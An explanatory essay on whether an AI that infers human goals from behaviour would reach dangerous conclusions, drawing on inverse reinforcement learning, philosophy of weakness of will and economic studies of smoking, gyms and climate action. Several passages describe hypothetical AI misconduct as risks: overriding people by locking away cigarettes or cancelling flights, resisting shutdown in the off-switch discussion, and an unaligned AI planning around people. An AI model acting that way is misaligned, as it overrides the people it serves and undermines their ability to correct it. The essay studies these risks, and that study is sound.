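# Whether a Capable AI Would Draw Dangerous Conclusions from Observed Human Behaviour

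## What could an AI conclude from watching people?

Researchers in preference learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, build systems that estimate what people want from their choices, ratings, words and actions. They hope these systems can serve people's goals without anyone having to write those goals down. But people often act against what they say they want, and a system that learns from their behaviour has to interpret the mismatch. Some interpretations would be dangerous for a powerful system to act on, and researchers disagree about how likely a capable system would be to adopt one of them.

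A smoker decides to quit, tells her friends so, and lights another cigarette after dinner. A man says the climate matters more to him than anything else, and he takes a dozen flights a year. What should an observer infer about each of them?

From the cigarettes alone, an observer might conclude that the smoker would rather smoke than not. If she also throws away half a packet every Sunday night and buys a new one on Monday, it looks more as though she wants to stop and keeps failing. The flyer's behaviour is harder to interpret. He may not mean what he says, or he may mean it but think that one passenger staying at home makes next to no difference while a carbon tax would make a large one. His mother may live on another continent, or he may book on impulse and regret it at the gate. His boarding passes fit all of these explanations. Although he wants a carbon tax, he has not asked anyone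 to cancel his tickets, and the right way to help him depends on why he flies.

### Goals, conduct and errors

Stated values are what people say they want or think is right, in conversation, votes or surveys. Revealed preferences, an idea from economics, are the preferences inferred from a person's choices by assuming that they always choose what they most want. By that measure, a smoker prefers smoking even if she says she wants to stop. A person's goals are what they want on reflection, though philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about what that is. The value–action gap is the difference between people's stated values and their conduct, whatever its cause.

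Computer scientists describe the same situation in terms of a policy, a reward function and a planner. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, including what it says, so the smoker's policy covers both lighting the cigarette and saying that she means to give up. A reward function is a numerical description of what an agent wants. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward for passing from state s to state s′ by action a. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends, then a number between −192 and +192 that depends on how the game ended and on the doubling cube. For someone in a garden, it might be positive for smelling a rose, though not a hundred times in a row, and negative for pricking a finger on the thorns. Utility measures how good it is to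 be in a state when all future rewards are counted too, so a cigarette can bring a positive reward and still leave the smoker in a state of lower utility.

The planner p is the process that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so π = p(R). It includes any errors in that process. An observer sees part of π and wants to know R.

People choose with limited time, knowledge, attention and self-control, a condition that economists and psychologists call bounded rationality. Russell's own example is a chess player who loses without meaning to. According to a 2020 article in Quanta Magazine, he concluded early on that full rationality is out of reach for people and machines alike, because neither can calculate which action now will lead to the best outcome trillions of actions later. He theorised that people approximate rationality crudely by pursuing vague long-term goals through medium-term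 ones and giving most of their attention to whatever is in front of them. The smoker, for example, pays more attention to the cigarette in front of her than to her health at seventy.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known method for inferring what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, such as the score in a game, and the program finds by trial and error which actions raise it. The inverse method, which Russell proposed in 1998 and later developed with Andrew Ng, starts from the actions and estimates the reward function behind them. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns something about how much she values coffee, and when. Whether the method infers a smoker's preferences correctly depends on the planner it assumes, meaning how it supposes she turns preferences into actions.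 If it assumes a flawless planner, her smoking implies that she ranks smoking above health, but if it assumes a planner that gives in to cravings, she may rank health higher. Her behaviour alone cannot show which ranking is hers, because different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same behaviour in every situation.

### Why designers want machines to learn goals

Russell objects to the obvious alternative, telling the machine what to do, because people are bad at it, as King Midas was when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. The same problem arises in ordinary engineering. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street would name collision avoidance as the goal of a self-driving car. Yet a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel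 sick. Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Programmers can add further goals, but they always leave some out.

A fixed objective also gives a capable machine a reason to resist correction. A robot whose sole purpose is to fetch coffee needs no instinct for survival to object to the off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has turned it off. Russell therefore wants machines that pursue human goals while remaining unsure what those goals are. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he put the idea as three principles:

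1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In the earlier essay, Russell worded the third principle more modestly, writing only that machines *can* learn about human values by observing people's choices. The book's version makes behaviour the source on which all the others rest. Speaking, voting and writing are behaviour too, so a machine following the principle need not believe the flyer's boarding passes over his opinions. Russell also counts the vast stock of written and filmed material about people, including their reactions to one another, as evidence a machine could use.

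The principles can be expressed mathematically as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one utility function that only the human knows, and the robot has to learn it while helping. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still bases such games on the three principles. Assistance games improve on plain inverse reinforcement learning because the human need not act as if nobody were watching. She can show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot can ask what a button does. But the basic game assumes that the human knows her own reward function. By "know", Russell means only that she acts as if she knew it, just as people can tell the sounds of "cat" and "cut" apart without being able to state the rule. The smoker fits even this weak sense poorly, since on most evenings she does not act as if she knew that she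 wanted to stop.

Russell acknowledges that people contradict themselves, give in to temptation and can think only so far ahead, which makes their conduct an imperfect guide to what they value. He expects that machines will need much better models of human thinking to learn from what people do. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised *Human Compatible* for his Alignment Newsletter, adds difficulties unrelated to weakness of will. Most actions are steps in plans that are themselves part of larger plans, and people never consider most of their alternatives. Shah had not considered becoming a fireman instead of writing his newsletter, so the fact that he was writing it is no evidence of which he would prefer. Requests also need interpretation. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee presumably believes that a nearby shop sells it at a reasonable price, and a robot that missed this might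 travel hundreds of miles to get one.

### From misreading to harm

The worry about a powerful system that learns in this way can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. The system learns what people want largely from their conduct.
2. People's conduct departs systematically from their goals.
3. The system does not separate goal from error correctly.
4. It acts on its conclusion with great power.

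Therefore, serious harm follows.

The word "systematically" matters in premise 2 because random mistakes do little to distort an inference. If a driver takes the wrong exit once in fifty trips, an observer can still tell where she lives. But when a smoker gives in every evening, the behaviour is regular enough to look like a preference. Regular lapses mislead only a learner that fails to recognise them as lapses, which is why premise 3 is the most disputed. Premise 4 determines how much harm the mistake does. A shopping app that overestimates how much someone likes cigarettes wastes a little of her money, but a system that makes the same mistake while managing a country's health service could shorten many lives.

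The argument is incomplete, because a wrong conclusion might do no harm, or someone might notice and correct it. It also needs the assumption that nobody corrects the system in time. Shah thinks it plausible that a machine's uncertainty about its objective would keep it open to being shut down, which would let people fix a faulty model of human behaviour as its mistakes came up. But he says it is not obvious to him that this is enough.

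A version of the argument written with the value–action gap in mind appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Its pseudonymous author, Beyond Singularity (2025), in *How the Human Psychological "Program" Undermines AI Alignment*, holds that systems trained on behavioural data risk fixing the gap in place on a superhuman scale. The post pairs what people say with what they do:

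| Domain | What people say | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Green shopping | 60–70% claim that they usually prefer eco-friendly brands | About 25% buy them when they cost at least 10% more |
| Animal welfare | 90% oppose factory farming | 99% of the meat sold in the United States comes from industrial farms |
| Honesty | Over 80% agree that keeping found money is wrong | 40–60% return lost wallets |
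| Hiring | Over 90% of HR managers endorse equal opportunity | Applicants with "white-sounding" names get about 50% more callbacks |

These figures support premise 2 less strongly than they seem to, because none of the rows, as given, follows the same individuals from statement to act. The meat row compares a share of people with a share of a market, and the hiring row compares a share of managers with a ratio of callbacks. The question in the first row leaves out price, so a shopper could answer truthfully and then buy the cheaper brand without contradiction. The table supports the claim that societies behave less well than their surveys suggest, but it does not show how many individuals fall short of goals they really hold. A system interpreting one person's conduct would need to know whether that person does.

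Beyond Singularity predicts several problems if developers ignore the gap between people's ideals and their behaviour: a recommendation engine that offsets one ethical prompt with ten that push consumption, advertising tuned ever more finely to instant gratification, and a biased hiring model whose output is used as ground truth for later models. It proposes aligning systems with people's ideals instead of their behaviour, but acknowledges that someone would have to choose the ideals. The proposal also carries another risk, because the post assumes that people's ideals represent them more truly than their behaviour does. That is probably right for the smoker, but buying a green brand costs money and praising one in a survey doesn't, so the purchase may be better evidence of what someone values.

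### Predicting, inferring, adopting, caring

A system can use what it observes in several ways, and confusing them makes the argument easy to misjudge. It can predict what people do. From the smoker's policy alone, it can correctly predict that she will light up after dinner, without any view about whether she wants to. It can infer people's goals, which also requires a planner, an account of where their choices go wrong. It can adopt what it observes, either by behaving as people do or by pursuing for itself what they pursue. Or it can care about people's goals, meaning that its own actions aim at fulfilling them.

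Russell's coffee robot should learn that its owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. In his scheme, the third principle leads a machine to infer what people want and the first makes it care about what they want, but a machine could do one without the other. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Help understanding preferences and evil* argued that an unaligned artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would almost certainly learn human values too, and would use that knowledge to plan around people while pursuing its own goals. A machine could also adopt human goals without caring about what people want. Russell told the journalist Amitabh Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that systems trained to imitate people are acquiring human-like objectives "for themselves".

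Better prediction is therefore no guarantee of better inference, and neither of them guarantees good intentions.

### Four dangerous conclusions

A conclusion here means any estimate or rule that guides what the system does, even if the system never states it. Four such conclusions would be dangerous in a powerful system.

| Conclusion | Acted on with the smoker | Acted on with the flyer |
|---|---|---|
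| Conduct shows people's real goals, and the system should serve them | Keep her supplied with cigarettes | Find him more flights, and cheaper ones |
| People err too much for the system to defer to them | Lock the cigarettes away and disregard her protests | Cancel his bookings and refuse to restore them |
| People's conduct is a model to copy | Make promises and break them | Profess concern for the climate and run up emissions |
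| People deserve condemnation or restraint | Give her interests less weight because she broke her word | Ground him as a punishment for hypocrisy |

A system can make two opposite mistakes about how reliably people act on what they want. It may assume that they make no errors, and so serve whatever they do as if it were what they want. Or it may put so much down to error that it learns little from a person's decisions, including the decision to switch it off, and stops letting them override its own estimate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) derives a robot's incentive to let itself be switched off from two assumptions, that the robot is uncertain what the human wants and that the human is somewhat rational. Watching the smoker for a month could undermine the second assumption. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a system that allows for more human error is less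 likely to feed the smoker's habit but more likely to overrule her.

An AI could copy people's behaviour without any theory of what they want. *The bad parent problem*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, raises the concern that powerful systems will learn both from instructions and from data about how the world really works, where deceit and ruthless competition often succeed. Children are in much the same position when their parents preach honesty but cheat on their taxes.

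Observation alone cannot justify condemning someone. Even if a system knew exactly what the flyer wanted and why he flew, it would need a standard for what people deserve before it could hold his flights against him, and a further reason to think it should enforce that standard. It would also have to be right that he is a hypocrite, and a man who votes for a carbon tax but flies to see his mother may not be one.

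## Why do people act against what they say they value?

The smoker seems to fail by her own standards, but the flyer may not be failing at all. Philosophers have argued about cases like the smoker's since Plato, and some have denied that anyone ever freely does what they believe is worse. If those philosophers are right, conduct is a better guide to what people want than premise 2 of the argument implies.

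### Can anyone act against their own better judgement?

Akrasia is acting freely against one's own judgement of which option is better overall, even if that judgement is foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives the example of a diner who chooses chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier. He isn't akratic, because he counts taste as well as health and thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. He would be akratic if he thought the cereal was better overall and ate the mousse anyway.

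In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates denies that people can know what is best and do something else because pleasure or fear overpowers their knowledge. He assumes that the good is whatever brings the most pleasure and the least pain in the long run. Saying that a man did something bad because pleasure overcame him then means that he did it because the good overcame him, which is absurd. He must instead have accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good, and since nobody would do that knowingly, he must have measured wrongly. Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is simply ignorance. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, as near objects do, and an art of measurement that corrects for distance would save us from this error.

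On Socrates' account, a smoker lights up because the cigarette in front of her looks better than it is. Her goal hasn't changed, so an observer who agrees with him should attribute her smoking to a bad estimate of the cigarette's value. This account has difficulty explaining the many smokers who can describe the risks accurately as they light up.

Aristotle thought the Socratic theory plainly contradicted experience, but he kept part of it. In book VII of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk still has his knowledge in a sense but cannot use it, and strong desire puts people in a similar condition. Suppose someone holds a general rule against tasting something, but also believes that sweet things are pleasant and notices that the thing in front of him is sweet. The rule forbids tasting it, but appetite can still lead him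 to eat it. Likewise, the smoker may know that cigarettes are ruining her lungs without applying that knowledge to the cigarette in her hand.

If a friend reminded a smoker of her reasons to quit, she might agree and go on smoking. Aristotle would not take her agreement as proof of knowledge in the full sense, since people in the grip of passion can recite Empedocles as actors recite their lines. His remarks are obscure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia* offers another interpretation, in which he merely refuses to call people practical knowers if they don't act on what they know.

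The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a conclusion like that of Socrates by a different argument. He argued that judgements about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct. Someone who accepts "I ought to stop" therefore accepts a command to herself, "let me stop", and nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it when they can. On this view, a smoker who could stop but doesn't can't really think that she ought to. Hare concluded that people's actions infallibly reveal their principles, which is very close to the assumption behind revealed preferences.

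Hare allowed for apparent exceptions. Someone may be psychologically unable to act otherwise, as he thought Medea was, or may say "I ought to" while meaning only that most people would say so. Both happen, but it is hard to believe they cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Hare with J. L. Austin, who described taking two segments of an ice-cream bombe at a college dinner where there was one for each guest. Austin did not snatch them or wolf them down, and he wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

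### Davidson's puzzle

In 1970 the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out the problem as three claims. He found all three plausible, but it seems they cannot all be true.

1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes herself free to do either, she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
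3. Akratic actions exist. People sometimes intentionally do *b* while believing that they could do *a* and judging that *a* would be better, all things considered.

Suppose the smoker judges it better to leave the cigarette in the packet than to smoke it. The second claim implies that she wants to leave it there more than she wants to smoke it, and the first then implies that she won't intentionally smoke it. But she does smoke it intentionally. Davidson conceded that nobody can prove that such actions exist, though he was certain that they do.

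Davidson's solution distinguishes a conditional judgement, that *a* is better "all things considered", from an outright judgement that *a* is better. The conditional judgement is made in the light of all the reasons the person has weighed. Similarly, a detective can judge that all the evidence he has seen points to one suspect without yet concluding that the suspect did it. The akratic smoker judges that her reasons, taken together, favour abstaining, but never reaches the outright judgement that abstaining is better. The second claim applies only to outright judgements, so all three claims can be true. She has not contradicted herself, but she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, under which people should perform the action they judge best on all the available reasons.

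Many philosophers think that Davidson explained too little. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed, has drunk much of a bottle of wine and has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he doesn't. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he keeps drinking. Davidson's theory says that Sam cannot act against his final verdict in this way. Alfred Mele argued that judging and wanting are less tightly linked, so a person can want a reward that seems close more strongly than she values it on reflection. Socrates had also noticed this effect of nearness, but he thought that it worked by distorting the person's judgement, whereas Mele thought that her judgement may be correct throughout.

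If desire can pull that hard, it is difficult to explain how the smoker acts freely. Gary Watson argued that she doesn't, at least when she gives in. According to Tappolet's survey, also called *Weakness of Will*, Watson thought that weak and compulsive people are equally unable to resist their desires. The weak person is to blame because she failed to develop ordinary self-control, which would have been enough to resist her desire but not a compulsion. Tappolet objects that we hold people responsible for the akratic act itself, which is different from blaming them for neglecting their self-control.

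The dispute over whether a smoker could have resisted a cigarette matters less to an observer trying to help her than to one assigning blame. Either way, the fact that she smoked it is poor evidence that she would choose to smoke if she thought it over.

People are sometimes right, though, to act against their own judgement. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery because Jim is Miss Watson's property, but he cares about Jim more than he realises and fails to do it. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and unhappy, her talents lie elsewhere, and one day she quits on impulse. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally, because quitting fits more of her beliefs and desires than her considered opinion does. Defenders of the traditional view answer that Emily still reasoned badly because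 she ignored her own conclusion, even if the result was good. They may be right, but an AI that forced Huck or Emily to follow their better judgement would harm somebody. People's considered opinions about what is best are evidence of their goals, but those opinions can be mistaken.

### Broken resolutions

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, which Holton thought other philosophers had mistaken for it. Suppose a man is convinced by every argument that he should give up meat, but goes on eating it. If he has never intended to stop and cheerfully says so, he is akratic and perhaps culpable, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and kept succumbing to steak, because he would then be breaking a resolution. Holton defines a resolution as an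 intention meant partly to hold firm against desires that the person expects to feel later, and weakness of will as unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of those desires. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, but sensibly drinks on the second day, is therefore not weak-willed.

Holton's main example is smoking. A smoker may prefer giving up soon to not giving up soon. Whenever someone offers her a cigarette, she may also prefer taking it to refusing it, since one cigarette does little harm and gives her a good deal of pleasure. These preferences don't contradict each other, because she can always smoke this one and give up afterwards. But if she acts on the stronger desire each time, she will never give up. Her preference for the single cigarette appears only when it is close, a pattern that some economists model with discounting that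 is steepest over short delays. A resolution to stop by a set date is meant to end the sequence, since smoking after that date would violate it.

Holton's theory was too neat as an account of what ordinary speakers mean by weakness of will. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May concluded from experiments that the everyday notion is a cluster concept whose use depends on several factors, and Stroud and Svirsky (2019) record in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that Holton had become less sure of his reading. The distinction between akrasia and abandoning a resolution still holds. Akrasia is a conflict between what someone does and what she thinks *at that moment*. To abandon a resolution, she need only act differently from how she earlier resolved to act, and she may have persuaded herself to change her mind in the meantime.

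Outsiders can't see what the smoker judges best as she strikes the match, but her friends heard her resolve to stop. If she tells herself in the evening that one more won't matter, she is no longer akratic, because she isn't acting against her judgement, but she has still broken her resolution. Alison McIntyre thinks such rationalising is usually worse than akrasia, since the akratic person at least stays clear-headed about her reasons. It is also more misleading to an observer, because a system that asked the smoker what she wanted only when she was reaching for the packet would be told that she wanted a cigarette, which would match her conduct perfectly.

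Some choices reveal even less about what a person values. According to a review of his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton points out that people often decide without judging their choice to be the best. They may be indifferent, unable to compare the options, or short of time. A system that treated every such decision as a ranking would infer preferences the person did not have.

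### What people pay to bind themselves

Economists have looked for self-control problems in behaviour that costs people money, such as paying for gym memberships. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, they gave up savings of about $600 over the course of their membership. Many also let more than two months pass between their last visit and cancelling.

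A learner that assumed people choose flawlessly would struggle to explain these members, whose contracts suggest that they value exercise more than their attendance does. One explanation is that they bought the contract to push themselves to go, since an extra visit costs nothing once they have paid the monthly fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier think it more likely that members overestimated their future self-control or efficiency. The delay in cancelling fits this second explanation, because someone using the fee to push herself has little reason to keep paying once she has stopped going. The contracts are therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge their future selves than that they recognise the problem and want protection from it.

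*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, 2010) tested a savings account designed to help smokers in the Philippines quit. Smokers who signed up deposited money, which earned no interest, and after six months took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity. The researchers offered the account to randomly selected smokers and compared them with a control group.

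About 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed. At six months, those who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and surprise tests at twelve months showed that the effect had lasted. If the offer did nothing for those who turned it down, the whole difference came from the 11% who signed, which implies an effect of more than 25 points among them.

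As an investment, such an account is terrible, because the best possible outcome is getting one's own money back without interest. It makes sense only for someone who now wants not to smoke but expects to want a cigarette later. A person who always chose what she most wanted would not need a penalty for smoking, since she could simply not smoke. The smoker's deposit is therefore evidence of a goal that her daily behaviour hides, and it is better evidence than telling a friend she wants to quit, because she could lose the money.

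The inference has limits, because a smoker might sign to please the person offering the account or because she misunderstood the terms. The deposit also shows that her wishes at two different times conflict, but not which wish should take priority. During a craving she might gladly pay to get out of the contract, and an observer could treat that payment as the evidence of what she values. In her case, there are reasons to side with the earlier wish. She formed it calmly, expecting the craving, and if she regrets each cigarette afterwards, the wish to stop is the one that keeps coming back. But those reasons come from the rest of her life, not from the deposit, and they wouldn't support holding someone to a vow to go without water.

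An observer also can't conclude that the other 89% were happy to smoke. Some presumably were, but others may have expected to stop without help, as the gym members expected to exercise, or may have been so sure of failing that a deposit seemed a waste of money. People will pay to guard against their own weakness only if they foresee it, so the absence of a commitment is rather weak evidence that they are content with what they do.

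The same problem appears in smartphone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a random subset a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Those with the tool cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% over twelve weeks. The researchers then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The 31% estimate depends on the model, while the 16% reduction is simply the difference between randomly chosen groups. Even the 31% estimate leaves more than two-thirds of social media use unexplained by weak self-control. A system would therefore be wrong to treat all time on Instagram either as a lapse or as what the user most wanted.

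### Is the flyer a hypocrite?

None of this may apply to the flyer, who may not struggle against temptation at all when he boards a plane. People usually call him a hypocrite, which is quite a different accusation from calling him weak.

Valentin Beck, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, argues in *Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity* (2023) that most people use the word "hypocrisy" too loosely. He defines it as feigned virtue, so saying one thing and doing another is not enough. The hypocrite must portray himself as living up to a norm that he fails to live up to, though he may have deceived himself as well as his audience. In Beck's example, Carlova usually drives a petrol car but posts a photograph of herself on a bicycle. Posting it is hypocritical if she wants people to take her for a regular cyclist, but not if she just likes the picture.

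By this test, a doctor who smokes can advise his patients to stop, provided he admits he hasn't managed it himself. For Beck, a frequent flyer is a climate hypocrite only if he misrepresents his own record, for instance by implying that he hardly ever flies. If he says openly that he flies a lot and wants a carbon tax, he is not a hypocrite, although Beck would still think he has some responsibility for his emissions.

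One might object that Beck exempts himself from the standard he applies to others. He answers that he blames governments for failing at something only they can do, such as pricing carbon across a whole economy, and doesn't hold them to a personal standard. The objection is stronger if he scolds his neighbours for flying, because the same standard then applies to him.

Critics of climate policy often infer beliefs from conduct, just as a naive learner would. They argue that activists can't really think climate change is serious because they don't live as they preach. The radio host Rush Limbaugh attacked Al Gore's consumption habits as early as 1993, and hired photographers have followed the campaigner Bill McKibben and published pictures of him with plastic shopping bags. McKibben wanted institutions to sell their fossil-fuel shares, so the pictures showed no inconsistency unless he had also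 promised never to use a plastic bag. Beck thinks the fossil-fuel lobby spreads such charges to move attention from political measures to private shopping, but the inference would be bad even from someone with no ulterior motive.

### Wanting everyone to cut, and not cutting

For example, suppose each person in a community of 1,000 can cut their emissions or carry on as before. Each person who cuts loses 100 and gives everyone, themselves included, a benefit of 1. Someone who cuts alone ends up 99 worse off. If all 1,000 cut, each loses 100 but receives 1,000, a gain of 900.

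| One person's choice | Nobody else cuts | 499 others cut | All 999 others cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cuts | −99 | 400 | 900 |
| He emits | 0 | 499 | 999 |

In every column he does better by emitting, and the difference is always 99. So if everyone looks only to his own interest, everyone emits and gets 0, when each could have had 900. Someone in this position can sincerely prefer that everyone cut and still emit, without any weakness of will or error of reasoning. He would also vote for a law that made everyone cut, himself included, because he would get 900 under the law instead of 0, whereas cutting alone would leave him with −99.

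An observer who saw only his emissions could correctly infer that he doesn't want to cut them *alone*. If it also concluded that he didn't want emissions cut, and a powerful system acted on that by helping to defeat the law, the defeat would cost him and each of his neighbours 900.

His conduct does reveal something about how much he cares for other people. By cutting alone he would give the other 999 people a benefit of 1 each, at a net cost to himself of 99. If he valued a stranger's gain as much as his own, he would cut, since the community would come out 900 ahead. He would cut even if he gave a stranger's gain only a tenth of the weight he gives his own, because a tenth of 999 is 99.9, which is still more than 99. So if he knows the figures and emits anyway, his regard for each of the others is below about a tenth of his regard for himself. He could still sincerely prefer that everyone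 cut.

Actual emissions are more complicated than this, because people gain and lose different amounts, and some, such as a commuter in a town with no buses, would have to give up too much to cut theirs. Beck thinks one of the circumstances that mitigate a person's failings is living in an economy that makes polluting normal and hides the harm it does. But he does not think the collective problem excuses everything, because changes in what consumers do can help start political change when special interests are blocking it.

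Many people may be in the flyer's position. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, 2024) reports on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would contribute 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their governments to do more. But when respondents estimated how many of their fellow citizens would contribute, the average guess was only 43%. People who are ready to do their share if others do theirs may hold back because they underestimate how many others would contribute.

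Contributing voluntarily is like cutting alone, which a purely self-interested person in the example would refuse to do. A "yes" from the 69% therefore indicates either some concern for others or a wish to sound concerned, and the survey cannot separate the two because nobody collected the money. Even a sincere "yes" covers only 1% of income, and someone might gladly pay that but refuse to give up a flight that matters far more to him.

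### When the cynic is right

Some professed concern is empty. Praising the environment often earns approval, so people have a reason to do it even if they don't care. When a man says that "we" ought to fly less and means only that this is the thing to say, he is using "ought" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense. Organisations have stronger motives than individuals, since a green reputation can be worth money. Beck cites Li and colleagues (2022), who examined Chevron, ExxonMobil, BP and Shell and found that their green rhetoric had grown while none of them was on the way to a clean-energy transition. He also condemns politicians who make a climate pledge while secretly funding their campaigns with fossil-fuel money.

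Sincere concern can also be weak. The flyer may honestly prefer a stable climate but care about it slightly less than about a weekend in Lisbon. He would then be exaggerating when he says the climate matters more to him than anything else. A dozen flights a year count against that claim, even if they don't cast doubt on his support for a carbon tax.

An observer can sometimes tell these people apart by looking at choices where the collective problem makes no difference. If an airline offered him the same seat with half the emissions for an extra pound, and he regularly refused, he would seem to care little about emissions. His vote is more limited evidence, because a single vote almost never decides an election, so he can vote for the tax with little risk that his vote will make him pay it. But the ballot is secret, so a hypocrite can't cast it to impress anyone watching.

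People act against what they say they value for various reasons, which imply different things about what they want. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person on the same day.

| Cause of the gap | Example | What it implies about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | The smoker resolves to stop and lights up after dinner | Her conduct understates how much she wants to stop, though her resolution could itself be mistaken |
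| Ignorance | A shopper who wants a low-carbon diet misjudges which foods are worst | The goal is as she states it, and what needs correcting is a belief |
| Constraint | A commuter would take the bus, but there isn't one | The choice shows what he prefers among the options he has, and says nothing about those he lacks |
| Collective action | A man emits and votes for a law that makes everyone cut | He wants everyone to cut and does not want to cut alone |
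| Conflicting values | The flyer cares about the climate and visits his mother overseas | Both goals are real, and the flight shows which weighed more on that occasion |
| Insincere speech | An oil company advertises its concern for the planet | Its conduct is the better evidence, and the statement mainly reveals a wish for approval |
| Changed mind | A woman who once swore off meat now sees nothing wrong with it | Her old statement is out of date, and her present conduct and opinion agree |

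## Can goals be worked out from behaviour alone?

To help someone whose words and conduct disagree, an observer has to find out why they disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is not enough to establish what that person wants, so an AI could not work this out from behaviour alone, however long it watched.

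They make the observer's task as easy as they can. The person always has a finite set of possible actions, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The observer already knows her complete policy, so it can predict what she would do in any situation, including those that never arise, and has nothing more to learn from watching her. It only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, which means that a person who wanted R and planned by p would behave exactly as she does.

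Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best. Another kind arises when an observer sees a rational person in only one environment, and the observer can resolve it by watching her in others. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a third kind, which arises when the observer allows for her being irrational, and which watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve.

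Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove it, let p be a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, so that p(R) = π for every R. For example, a woman who knits every evening might want above all to win the Tour de France, but have a planner that outputs knitting whatever she wants.

Nobody believes this about the knitter, but she has done nothing to refute it. To judge how well a goal explains her behaviour, an observer has to consider all the planners she might have and weight each by how probable it was to begin with:

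P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

Her behaviour does not supply P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* do not imply what *ought* to be without a further premise.

### Five explanations of a dieter

Suppose a dieter makes two choices a day. At breakfast she eats porridge instead of the pastry, and at an office party in the afternoon she eats the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that anyone could construct from her policy without understanding her.

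One pair combines an indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour for every reward function, with a reward of zero for everything, so the dieter has no goals. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, the dieter is perfectly rational and ate the cake because she wanted it. The remaining pair reverses both parts of the greedy one. Its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, so she hates cake and errs every time she chooses.

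Her friends would say instead that she wants to be healthy but gives in when there is cake in front of her. That pair is compatible with her policy too, but so is its exact reverse, in which she wants to ruin her health. In that case, she fails when she eats the porridge and gets what she wants only at the party.

| Explanation | Reward for porridge / pastry | Reward for eating / refusing cake | Planner | Best menu for her |
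|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the higher reward | Porridge, cake |
| Creature without goals | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Eats porridge and cake whatever the rewards | All menus equal |
| Cake-hater who always errs | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the lower reward | Pastry, no cake |
| Weak-willed seeker of health | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher reward, but eats any cake in front of her | Porridge, no cake |
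| The seeker of health, reversed | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Flips the sign of every reward, then plans as in the row above | Pastry, cake |

Every row predicts porridge followed by cake, but an AI planning her meals could find support in the table for any of the four possible menus.

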